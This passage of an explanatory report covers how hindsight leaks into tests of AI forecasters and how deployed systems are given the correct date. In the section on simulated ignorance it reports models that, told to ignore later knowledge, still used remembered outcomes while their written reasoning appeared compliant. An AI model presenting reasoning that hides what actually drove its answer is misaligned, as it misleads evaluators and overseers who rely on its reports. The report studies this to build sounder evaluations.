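Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that the filter may miss statements that only imply their timing. The search service still ranks pages with current software, so hints like those in the "wuhan" search can remain. The rule for admitting questions uses the model's stated cutoff or a similar date, which may not match the model's actual knowledge.

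### Restricted sources and frozen snapshots

A researcher can avoid the live web. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* suggests limiting searches to sources with reliable dates, such as some news sites and Wikipedia, which stores every past version of an article. This would exclude social media, company pages and specialist sites, so the test would no longer measure how well a model searches the whole web.

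Stored news can still have the wrong date. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses a fixed collection of news articles from March 2025 to May 2026. It takes each article's date from the page's data and uses the collection date only when the page has no date. If a newspaper published an article on Monday and updated it on Wednesday, and a crawler copied it on Thursday, the collection could contain Wednesday's text with Monday's date. Using the date of the copy would prevent this, but the article would become available three days late.

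A frozen snapshot stores the pages needed for each question before its outcome is known, so later edits, new related-article boxes and wrong timestamps can't reveal the outcome. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) is a backtest built this way, with tens of thousands of stored pages for each of several hundred questions. Wildman and colleagues report that its results were comparable to forecasts made with the internet on questions that were still open. FutureSearch, the company behind the backtest, is now on its third edition, which has 2,386 questions.

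The order of the search results can still reveal the outcome. When a model searches the snapshot, Google's live search ranks the pages, and the system then drops any that aren't in the snapshot. A page that became prominent because of the outcome may therefore come first. The developers acknowledge this, and no one has measured its effect. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second edition can detect differences of 0.004 in the Brier score, so even a small effect could matter. A ranking leak could be that large, and it might help a model that searches more often than others.

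A snapshot also limits the model to pages that someone thought to collect. A model that tries an unusual but useful search may find nothing, and so score no better than one that never tried it. Researchers also have to start collecting pages before the outcome, so they can't build a new snapshot for a period that has already passed. They need new snapshots regularly, because later models may learn the outcomes in training.

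Wang and colleagues tried to avoid several of these limits with an archive of 20.1 million news pages, all copied before the forecast date, and 684 past versions of Wikipedia articles. Its search ranks results by matching words and uses word counts only from the archive, so later events can't affect the order. Because the news pages weren't collected for particular questions, researchers can write new questions about any past date the archive covers.

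The researchers also compared the archive with their filtered web search on 287 questions, which allows a rough check for leaks. The table shows results for four of the eight models, converted to Brier scores.

| Model | No search | Archive only | Filtered web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.176 |
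| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.183 |

Searching the archive alone produced most of the improvement, so leaks can't account for most of what search added. All eight models did slightly better with the filtered web than with the archive. The web's extra pages could explain the difference, especially for technology, health and culture, where company and industry sites often have the best evidence. A few remaining leaks could also explain it, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

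### Storing the search results themselves

A researcher can avoid the ranking problem and still use commercial search engines by running the searches while the question is open and saving the results exactly as returned. Tao and colleagues did this for 150 questions, sending queries to four search services every two days and saving about 131,000 results. The searches cost only about $130. Models can later read the saved results in the order they arrived, and neither the pages nor their ranking can reflect an outcome that hadn't happened when the search was run.

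The researchers had to filter even these results. They hid pages that showed the market's current price, because a model could copy the price instead of making its own forecast. They also hid pages with future dates, which were mostly previews dated to the day of the event.

The main drawback is that the tested model can't choose its own searches. Another language model wrote the queries when the results were collected, and every tested model gets those same results. This makes it easier to compare how well models use evidence, but it doesn't test how well they find it, which seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers examined cases where the models did much worse than the market, the most common cause was public information missing from the stored results. Gemini's Brier score was also 0.043 worse with one search service's results than with another's, a larger difference than the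 0.027 between the best and worst of the four main models.

The method is also slow to start, because someone has to choose the questions and begin collecting before the events happen. In the first batch, 109 of the 150 questions were about sports and culture, so its results may not apply to elections or wars.

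## Forecasting tests in which the model already knows the outcome

A backtest is unfair if the model learned the outcome in training, even if the search results don't reveal it. For example, a researcher might supply only pages about the Larkfield Tunnel stored on 1 October 2026, but a model trained on text up to December 2026 may have learned from that text that the tunnel reopened on 2 November.

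Researchers can avoid this problem by using only questions that resolved after a model's training ended. To compare several models, however, they need questions that resolved after the latest of the models' cutoffs, which leaves few. Some have therefore tried cutoff instructions, such as "use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023". These are easy to add, can be used with closed models, and would make years of old questions usable if models could follow them. The FinDendro results described earlier give reason to doubt that they can, because telling models an earlier date often changed how they labelled their answers but hardly changed their accuracy.

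### How little memory it takes

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome clearly for its score to improve. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leaked forecast as a mixture of the outcome and the honest forecast, meaning the one the model would have made without the leak. If w is the weight on the outcome:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome  
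leaked Brier score = (1 − w)² × honest Brier score

If a model with no memory of the outcome would give the tunnel a 60% chance of opening, and the tunnel opens, the Brier score is 0.16. A vague memory of the outcome that moves the forecast from 60% to 80%, halfway to certainty, lowers the score to 0.04, removing three quarters of the error.

To test this on a real model, Zhang and Stadie gave two copies of Qwen3.5-35B extra training on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy and left them out for the other. One document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. Leakage helped most on the questions that the uninformed copy forecast worst. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.128 on the worst fifth of questions and 0.010 on the best fifth. The extra training was short compared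 with pretraining, so the gains may differ for outcomes that a model learns during pretraining.

### Simulated ignorance

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a cutoff instruction makes a model forecast as if it didn't know the outcome. They gave nine models yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. The paper gives the total number of questions as both 470 and 477. Its table lists 201 early and 276 late questions for models with complete results, which adds up to 477.

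The early questions resolved before April 2024, the earliest of the nine models' cutoffs, so every model had probably seen the answers. The late ones were meant to resolve after January 2025, the latest cutoff. The models answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then compared the average Brier scores:

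gap = average score on late questions − average score on early questions

A positive gap means the model did better on the questions whose answers it had probably seen. If the instruction worked and the two sets were equally hard, the gap would be about zero.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of events is harder for models to suppress when those events received a lot of news coverage.

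| With the cutoff instruction | Three reasoning models | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, direct answers | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Gap, step-by-step reasoning | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Reasoning judged logically consistent | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| Reasoning with no reference to later events | 98.8% | 98.2% |

The last two rows come from GPT-4o's check of the written reasoning, which agreed with human annotators on 94% of a sample of 36. Almost none of the reasoning showed signs of leakage, but the gap remained, so a researcher can't rule out leakage by reading the reasoning.

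The evidence that reasoning models are worse at following the instruction is weaker. There were only three of them, and they may have remembered more outcomes than the other models. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning models' training rewards both correct answers and reasoning that looks compliant, but they didn't compare the same model before and after such training.

Some violations were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability on an early question about whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the application, which it wasn't supposed to know. It gave a 67% probability that a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, based on the usual rate of about one signing a month, but no country signed.

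### Whether later questions are harder

The gap could also arise if the late questions were harder. To check, Li and colleagues looked at the Metaculus community's forecasts from the first two weeks after each question opened. These scored 0.232 on early questions and 0.243 on late ones, so people found the two sets about equally hard.

The paper compares this human difference of 0.011 with a difference of 0.13 for the models (0.11 on early questions and 0.24 on late ones). It describes 0.13 as the gap under the instruction, but that figure is well above the values in the table. The figure fits the gap without the instruction better, since 52% of 0.13 is about 0.07.

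The human comparison also doesn't account for people's access to current news before answering either set of questions. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would forecast every question as if from the start of 2023, at most about 15 months ahead for the early questions but two years or more for the late ones. It should do worse on the late questions even with no leakage, so a gap of zero is too strict a standard.

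Comparing two models on the same questions avoids part of this problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than GPT-5.1, with a Brier score of 0.136 against 0.204. GPT-5.1's cutoff was September 2024, while DeepSeek's training data probably covered most of the outcomes. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 scored 0.21 and DeepSeek scored 0.23, so DeepSeek wasn't the better forecaster in general.

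But the two models differ in more than their cutoffs, and DeepSeek would have had newer background knowledge even on questions whose outcomes it hadn't seen. The paper also gives DeepSeek's cutoff as both December 2024 and January 2025, which matters for questions that resolved at the end of the year.

The dates of the questions are also a little uncertain. The paper's rule excludes questions from late 2024 from both the early and late sets, but one of its late examples asks whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025, which is not after the latest cutoff. Such mistakes would tend to make the gap look smaller, because some models' training data might include the answers to supposedly unseen questions.

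Zhang and Stadie object more generally that a model's forecasts get worse as its knowledge ages, even without leakage, because it knows more about the months just before its cutoff than about the months after it. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four still did significantly better on the earlier half of these questions, by up to 0.061 when measured as an improvement over the crowd's Brier score. None of the outcomes could have been in their training data, yet the usual comparison of earlier and later scores would have flagged all four for leakage.

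They prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate leakage from this ageing of knowledge. One way to tell them apart is to look for a sudden change at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes should stop abruptly. This test found a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, compared with forecasts that GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 had made before the outcomes were known. It found no significant drop for GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek-V3.1 at their own cutoffs, but it could have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11.

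Li and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1's Brier score rose suddenly by about 0.13 after September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 after January 2025. Harder questions would have affected both models at the same time, so leakage probably explains a good part of the gap. But some of the remaining 52% may come from ageing knowledge and the longer time between the simulated date and the late questions, so it doesn't measure how much the models remembered.

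### Facts and their consequences

Cutoff instructions work better when a question asks directly about the fact a model is supposed to ignore. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this with three sets of questions:

- 675 about facts, such as who is the US president
- 303 about words whose meaning changed, such as "TikTok", which once meant the sound of a clock
- 689 about consequences, where a later event changed the answer without appearing in the question

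In one question about consequences, the model was asked when the Tokyo Olympics took place, with the cutoff set to 2018. The Games were scheduled for 2020, and COVID-19 delayed them to 2021. A model that disregards the pandemic should answer 2020, but nothing in the question indicates that the pandemic is relevant.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B changed their answers as intended on 82.5% of the questions about facts, 70.0% of those about word meanings, and 19.2% of those about consequences. Forecasting questions are more like the questions about consequences. A question about an election rarely mentions the scandal or withdrawal that decided it, so that later event can affect a model's forecast even if the model doesn't name it.

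Reasoning models did much better on consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48–53%, depending on the wording of the instruction. Li and colleagues found larger gaps, but on a different task. For the Olympics question, a model can work out that the pandemic came after 2018 and choose the original date. For a forecast, it would have to work out what probability it would have given without knowing the outcome, and it has no earlier answer to go back to.

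In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the instruction by having the model restate its cutoff in a short sentence, then recall relevant facts from before that date, and only then answer. These are the shares of correct answers on consequences, using a stricter measure and fewer questions than the original test.

| Model | Plain instruction | "Think step by step" added | Restate the cutoff, then recall facts |
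|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step halved its success rate, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the later events. Restating the cutoff helped all three models, but even the best method failed on at least about 30% of the questions. In another test, Asai and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B whether historical events had ever occurred, with the cutoff set up to nine years before the event. The combined method raised success from 72.0% to 89.5%, but they didn't test whether the method makes forecasts fairer.

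### Why better compliance proves little

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that researchers can't confirm from a model's answers that it has stopped using what it remembers. If a model becomes less accurate when told to ignore everything after a cutoff date, it may have done so, or it may remember the outcome and be imitating a less accurate forecaster. A correct forecast is just as ambiguous, because it could come from skill or memory.

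In their own test, telling GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 didn't reduce its accuracy. They asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in a given quarter, as it had about half the time. The model was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. After its real cutoff, in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time. The 40% figure is imprecise because it covers at most about eight quarters, but the model's near-perfect accuracy in the period it was supposed to ignore is hard to explain unless it remembered the outcomes.

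Hiding names and dates is another common precaution. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from transcripts of companies' earnings calls. GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from one transcript, which mentioned production delays, retail sales and a change in tax law. It also identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft from all of their transcripts.

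Hindsight can also affect tasks that don't look like forecasts. For example, a model that has learned about the 2008 crash might call an article about the housing market negative when a reader in 2007 might have called it optimistic. Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider older text safe only for tasks whose answers wouldn't change with later knowledge, such as copying out a company's name.

### When the date prompts the memory

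A cutoff instruction has to name a date, and the date itself can bring back what the model knows about the period. In HindsightBench, Jia gave 15 models monthly snapshots of US economic data, containing only figures published by that month, and asked for eight market predictions from each. Some prompts included the date and others left it out. Jia measured how much more often a model predicted falling prices in 11 crisis months, such as those from September 2008 to February 2009, than in 36 calm ones:

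crisis gap = share of falling predictions in crisis months − share in calm months  
effect of the date = crisis gap with the date − crisis gap without it

Adding the date widened the crisis gap by 23.7 percentage points for one of the Qwen3.6 models. The effect was statistically significant in all six models from 2026 and in four of five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it.

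Jia then kept the data unchanged and shifted the date by 66 months. The pessimism tended to follow the false date. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the crisis gap was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted the months by their false dates than by their true ones.

This result shows that models draw on what they know about a period, but not all of that knowledge is hindsight. An investor in October 2008 already knew about the crisis and had good reason to expect prices to fall. The result is more troubling for a month just before a crisis became obvious, because the same prompt could then lead the model to use its knowledge of what came next.

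Leaving the date out doesn't fully solve the problem either. In GPT-5.4-mini, other details that identified the period accounted for 57% of the total effect, more than the date itself.

### Models trained up to a fixed date

Models trained only on text up to a fixed date, like those in the FinDendro test, cannot have learned later outcomes. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes two small models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with a separate version of each for every year from 1999 to 2024. The researchers first trained the models on several passes through 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000, then added later text year by year. A researcher can test a forecast for 2009 on the version whose training text stops at the end of 2008.

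Fine-tuning can introduce facts from after a model's cutoff, because people or newer models usually write the example conversations. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each fine-tuned on examples based on web pages from its cutoff year. A newer model wrote the questions and answers, but a program accepted only those made up of words from the source page and common words such as conjunctions and pronouns. The researchers selected pages by the date a crawler copied them, which keeps out later edits.

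Even careful dating can fail, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that some publication dates in ChronoGPT's training text may be wrong. The paper tested for leaks by asking the models who won US presidential elections. The 1999 version passed by getting all five later elections wrong, but its answer for 2020 began with "Obama". That is a strange answer for a model trained only on text from before 2000, and it may mean that some later text got in.

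These models let researchers measure how much hindsight helps. Yan and colleagues had DatedGPT judge whether 61,290 news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares, then simulated trading on its answers and calculated the Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with how much they vary. The ratio was 3.20 when each headline was read by a version from the year before it, and 3.65 when the 2024 version read them all, so most of the result remained without hindsight. A study by He and colleagues also found that hindsight had only a modest effect on predicting share prices from news, since ChronoBERT did about as well as the much larger Llama 3.1. These findings may not carry over to elections or wars, where a single remembered fact can settle the question.

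The main drawback is that the models are weak. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained larger ones, with 4 billion weights, on up to a trillion tokens. The 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and language understanding, up from 48.9% for ChronoGPT. Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary model of the same size, averaged 69.2%, and Gemma 3 1B, a quarter of the size, averaged 58.5%. The gap with Gemma 3 4B was small on sentence completion (72.2% against 76.0%) and large on easy science questions (54.4% against 81.8%). The researchers nevertheless conclude that removing hindsight reduces performance very little.

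Larger models with a fixed cutoff date exist, but their cutoffs are much earlier. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that talkie still leaked later information. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

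A date-limited model also can't show how well a leading model would have forecast, because it is a different model. DatedGPT is more useful for measuring hindsight, as in the headline test, and Yan and colleagues don't propose it as a replacement for leading models.

### Tests on unresolved questions

If nobody knows the answer when a model makes its forecast, neither training nor search can reveal it. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions of this kind. According to Epoch AI, some come from prediction markets, and software generates the rest from databases of economic figures, share prices and armed conflicts. New questions are added regularly, and because entrants answer different questions, the scoring adjusts for difficulty. Scores run from 0% to 100%, and an uninformed guess gets 50%. FutureX, another live benchmark, tests agents on questions about upcoming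 events.

An advantage on old questions can disappear in a live test. The models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* averaged 0.11 (lower is better) on questions from before their cutoffs. Tao and colleagues found that on their live questions, no model without search results beat a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25.

The best AI forecasters now seem to be about as accurate as the best human forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. The institute expected models to catch up in late 2026, but in July 2026 it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that they probably already had. However, the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark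 in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical estimate of how they would do on newer questions.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to this use of an old human baseline. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment reports Brier scores on market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI in spring 2026.

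A test in which people and AI systems forecast at the same time avoids that objection. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
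| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the combined ranking, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. Most of these systems are built specially for forecasting, and Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

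A live test can still reward copying instead of forecasting skill. On its market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, so a model can do well by repeating it. In a forum post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entrants with the prices they received. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none clearly did better than the price, and 442 did worse. The outcome hasn't leaked, but a model can answer these questions without making its own estimate. The test by Tao and colleagues required one by hiding prices.

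### The cost of waiting

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that a live test can take months or years. If a researcher had asked Claude Fable 5.1 on its release day about events a year away, the outcomes would be known on the first day Anthropic may retire the model. The results would describe a model that many users had already replaced.

Early results can also mislead, because some questions resolve sooner than others. According to Good Judgment, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in March 2026. By April, after more questions had resolved, only one was ahead.

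Researchers can shorten the wait for outcomes by asking about the near future. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), models estimate economic figures shortly before their official release. But skill at estimating next week's inflation figure may not carry over to questions about the next five years, and only a long test can show whether it does.

Live questions, like frozen snapshots, need replacing as the outcomes enter newer models' training data. *Hindcast* (2026) also points out this problem. The old forecasts remain useful, though, because the models made them before anyone knew the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie used such forecasts from ForecastBench's archive as the clean comparison for GPT-5.5.

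## Ways to give a deployed system the right date

A developer can correct a model's sense of the date at several points, from the system prompt to the model's training, but each remedy fixes only some errors. For instance, a correct date in the prompt doesn't show how old a web page is, and labelling pages with their dates doesn't help a model that never searches.

### Today's date and the cutoff in the system prompt

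The simplest remedy is to put today's date and the stated cutoff in the system prompt, so that the model can work out how many months are missing from its training data. The 9 November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published prompt for that model, gives the end of May 2026 as the cutoff and has a slot for the current date and time. Anthropic tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if they were talking to someone from the current date.

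The prompt also covers events after the cutoff. If a user asks who holds an office, Claude should give the most recent name it knows, warn that it may be out of date and suggest a web search. If a user mentions a later event that Claude can't check, Claude should neither confirm nor deny that it happened. This should prevent errors like ChatGPT's false denial that Nicolás Maduro had been captured, but the user still doesn't find out whether the event happened.

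Anthropic also uses the prompt to tell Claude about one later event. In June 2026 the company suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Anthropic adds that this notice is Claude's only source for the event, and instructs Claude to look for newer information if it can search. According to the software developer Simon Willison, an earlier Claude prompt had a note about the US president, because the model would otherwise deny that Donald Trump held the office. Anthropic removed the note for Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data was newer. Such notes can cover only a few events, and someone has to keep them current.

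Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published text is one version, used in some chats with web search off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions used with search on. Its prompt updates don't apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model, so programmers using it should supply the date themselves.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* instead advises programmers to remove the current date from prompts, because the model already has it in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, found that GPT-5 gave the correct date through the API even when the only instruction was to speak French, so OpenAI must have been adding the date without showing it. The prompting section of *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide to its current models, has no advice on the date.

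OpenAI suggests adding a date when the application needs one other than the current date in UTC, such as the user's local date or the day a policy took effect. At 17:00 on 5 December in Los Angeles, it is already 01:00 on 6 December in UTC. A model that relies on UTC could tell a user there that a deadline of 5 December has passed.

Stating a cutoff can also help. OpenAI confirmed in a forum thread, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, that it added a cutoff sentence for GPT-4o mini because the model otherwise made more mistakes about the past year. But an inserted cutoff can be wrong. dmarkin reported in *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* that GPT-5.4's hidden prompt gave a cutoff of June 2024. A reply cited OpenAI's documentation as giving 31 August 2025, 14 months later. A model may doubt things it knows if the stated cutoff is too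 early, or fail to search when it should if the cutoff is too late.

The website Tabbit reproduces Google's suggested instructions for Gemini 3 Flash. They require the model to use the supplied date when it writes search queries, and they include the sentence "Remember it is 2026 this year." Tabbit notes that the application should fill in the year each time it runs. If a programmer copies the sentence unchanged, it will be wrong from 1 January 2027.

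The suggested cutoff of January 2025 can also become outdated. Google gives the same cutoff for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but requests for that model now go to one with a later cutoff.

None of these documents reports how much the instructions help. The best evidence for supplying the date comes from Su and colleagues' test with past appointments. Adding today's date to the question more than halved the number of answers that treated the appointment as upcoming. A date in the prompt has much less effect on a model's verb tenses, and Gemini 3 Pro once took a correct date as a sign that it was being tested.

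### Deciding when to search

A model that knows the date may still answer from memory. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 suggests a rule under which the model starts with one broad search and searches again only for certain reasons, such as a missing date or an important unsupported claim. The guide also warns against treating a lack of evidence as a "no".

An outdated page, such as the council's page announcing the Larkfield Tunnel's reopening, can satisfy this rule. Developers could also require the model to search again if its newest source predates the event in question.

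A rule that looks for words such as "latest" or "today" would also miss indirect requests, like the ones that led models to recommend dead people for future work. A better rule would be to search whenever the answer depends on something that could have changed, such as whether a person is alive or still holds a post. The rule should also cover the last few months before the cutoff, because models know less about that period.

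Some systems leave this decision to a separate program, called a router. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar, 2026) describes one that sorts questions into current, historical and timeless. The paper compares hand-written rules with a router trained on 80,145 questions. The two led to equally correct answers on all 770 test questions, but the trained router removed the need for a hand-written list of trivia questions that don't require a search.

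The TempoRAG system could also search again when the evidence seemed insufficient. The extra searches made it slower but did not increase the number of correct answers, which suggests that repeated searching helps only if the model can identify what information is missing.

### Putting the right date in the query

The model should replace relative expressions with dates before searching. On 6 December 2026, "last year" means 2025 and "last quarter" usually means July to September 2026. TempoRAG doesn't convert phrases like "last year", so it may miss the period the user means.

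Adding the current year to every query isn't a good solution, because the year would be wrong for questions about the past, and a page that announces a new minister may not contain it. For a question about the present, the model could run one query with the year and one without it. The evidence that supplying the date improves queries is mostly anecdotal. For example, one Cursor user found that it seemed to stop Claude from searching for 2024.

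### Ranking pages by relevance and time

Search software usually ranks text by how closely its meaning matches the query. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, adds a score for recency:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days / half-life)

The half-life is the number of days in which the recency part falls by half. Grofsky's default is 14 days, chosen for cybersecurity records. Here is how the formula would rank three pages for the question "Is the Larkfield Tunnel open?" on 6 December 2026, with invented similarities:

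| Page | Similarity | Age | Score, 14-day half-life | Score, 60-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council page of 14 September | 0.90 | 83 days | 0.635 | 0.745 |
| Newspaper report of 3 November | 0.80 | 33 days | 0.619 | 0.765 |
| Article of 5 December about another tunnel | 0.60 | 1 day | 0.706 | 0.717 |

Ranking by similarity alone puts the council's outdated page first. With a 14-day half-life, the article about the wrong tunnel ranks first because it is new. Only the 60-day half-life puts the newspaper report first.

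The formula also depends on accurate dates. The council page was last updated on 20 November, but only to correct a telephone number. If the software used that date, the page would rank first with either half-life, scoring 0.766 or 0.879.

In Grofsky's test on descriptions of software vulnerabilities, ranking by similarity never put the newest relevant item in the top ten. The combined score did so 60% of the time, compared with 20% for sorting the most similar items by date. On a set of 849,579 login records, the success rate was 100% with adjusted settings but 0% with the defaults.

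Grofsky scored every document in the collection, because the newest one was often missing from the most similar results. A developer who relies on a commercial search engine usually can't do this. Reordering the ten pages the engine returns won't help if the right page isn't among them.

*Chronofy* (2026) also found that the best rate of decay depends on the subject, ranging from zero for stable medical diagnoses to a high value for political events, and that ranking by recency alone was harmful. These results show the best case because the tests supplied the correct dates. When the software had to extract the time a question referred to, it succeeded in only 37.8% of cases.

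### FreshPrompt and dated passages

Once the system has chosen its pages, it can show the model when each one was written. An influential early method was FreshPrompt, which Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2024), in *FreshLLMs*, developed for models without built-in search. It works as follows:

1. The software sends the user's question to Google word for word.
2. It collects the ordinary results along with extras such as Google's answer box and related questions.
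3. It puts each result in the same format, with the source, date, title, extract and highlighted words.
4. It sorts the results from oldest to newest and keeps the last ten, so that the newest is closest to the question.
5. It places five worked examples at the start of the prompt, each showing how to reason from dated results to a current answer.
6. The model reads the examples, the results and the question, then reasons and answers.

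On 500 questions in April 2023, FreshPrompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 28.6% to 75.6%, with no credit for answers containing a false or outdated claim. For facts that change at least once a year, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 59.2%.

Most of the gain seems to have come from the search results themselves. Vu and colleagues found that accuracy was 61.4% with one result and 77.6% with 15. When they removed the dates, sources and other labels but kept the results in date order, accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, or four questions. Putting those unlabelled results in random order lowered accuracy by another 2.4 points. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and results in date order still give the model some information about time.

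FreshPrompt gives each result a single date, which can't separate the publication of a page from the event it describes. A fuller label for the council's page might read:

- **Published:** 14 September 2026
- **Last updated:** 20 November 2026, telephone number only
- **Event:** reopening of the tunnel, planned for 2 November 2026
- **Outcome:** not reported on this page

Vu and colleagues didn't test such labels. Later studies suggest they might help, since GPT-4o became less accurate when dates were removed from passages about the wrong period. But a misleading label can do harm. For example, models chose the older version of a page because its collection date matched the question.

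If the software can't find a date, it should mark the date as unknown. In one of its tests, TempoRAG gave undated passages the date 1 January 1970, which would make a new page look more than 50 years old.

### Newer systems that search by period

A preference for new pages doesn't help with a question about 2016. Several newer systems therefore measure how far in time a page is from the period in the question. *FRESCO* (2026) describes one called TempRALM, which adds more to a document's score the closer its date is to the question's date. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) treats every event inside the period as equally close and lowers the score of events outside it.

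TempoRAG uses a window of dates whose width depends on the question. It starts with about four months on either side of an exact date, one year for a year with no month or day, and five years for a decade, and widens the window if it finds nothing. Agarwal and colleagues compared this with a fixed window of two years on either side.

| Test | Adjustable window | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 77 questions written from templates | 94.8% | 93.5% |
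| 193 questions about six new subjects | 76.2% | 68.4% |
| 500 questions from the TimeQA benchmark | 29.6% | 27.0% |

Only the difference in the second row is statistically significant. The last row uses a looser measure, which mostly checks whether the chosen sentence contains the answer. On those questions, a system that simply favoured documents from nearby years scored 23.4%, significantly worse than TempoRAG.

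Removing parts of TempoRAG one at a time showed that most of its gains came from discarding passages about the wrong subject and choosing sentences that fit the date. The tests used a small program that extracts answers from text, so a large language model might benefit less. They also fixed "today" at 1 October 2025, more than a year before the paper came out, so a deployed version would need the real date.

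The largest measured gain came from removing outdated values before the search, but that works only if someone has recorded when each value changed.

### Clocks, calendars and timestamps

The date in a system prompt can become outdated during a conversation. An earlier version of *System prompts* stated that Anthropic supplies the current date at the start of every conversation. If an application fills in the date only once and the user returns nine days later, the date will be nine days behind.

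A clock tool avoids this by giving the time whenever the model requests it. But the model has to use the tool and then act on the result. In Su and colleagues' test, models often checked the clock and still told users to prepare for an appointment that had already passed.

A calendar tool can also compare dates and return a result such as "2 November was 34 days ago". Stating directly that the appointment had passed eliminated that error.

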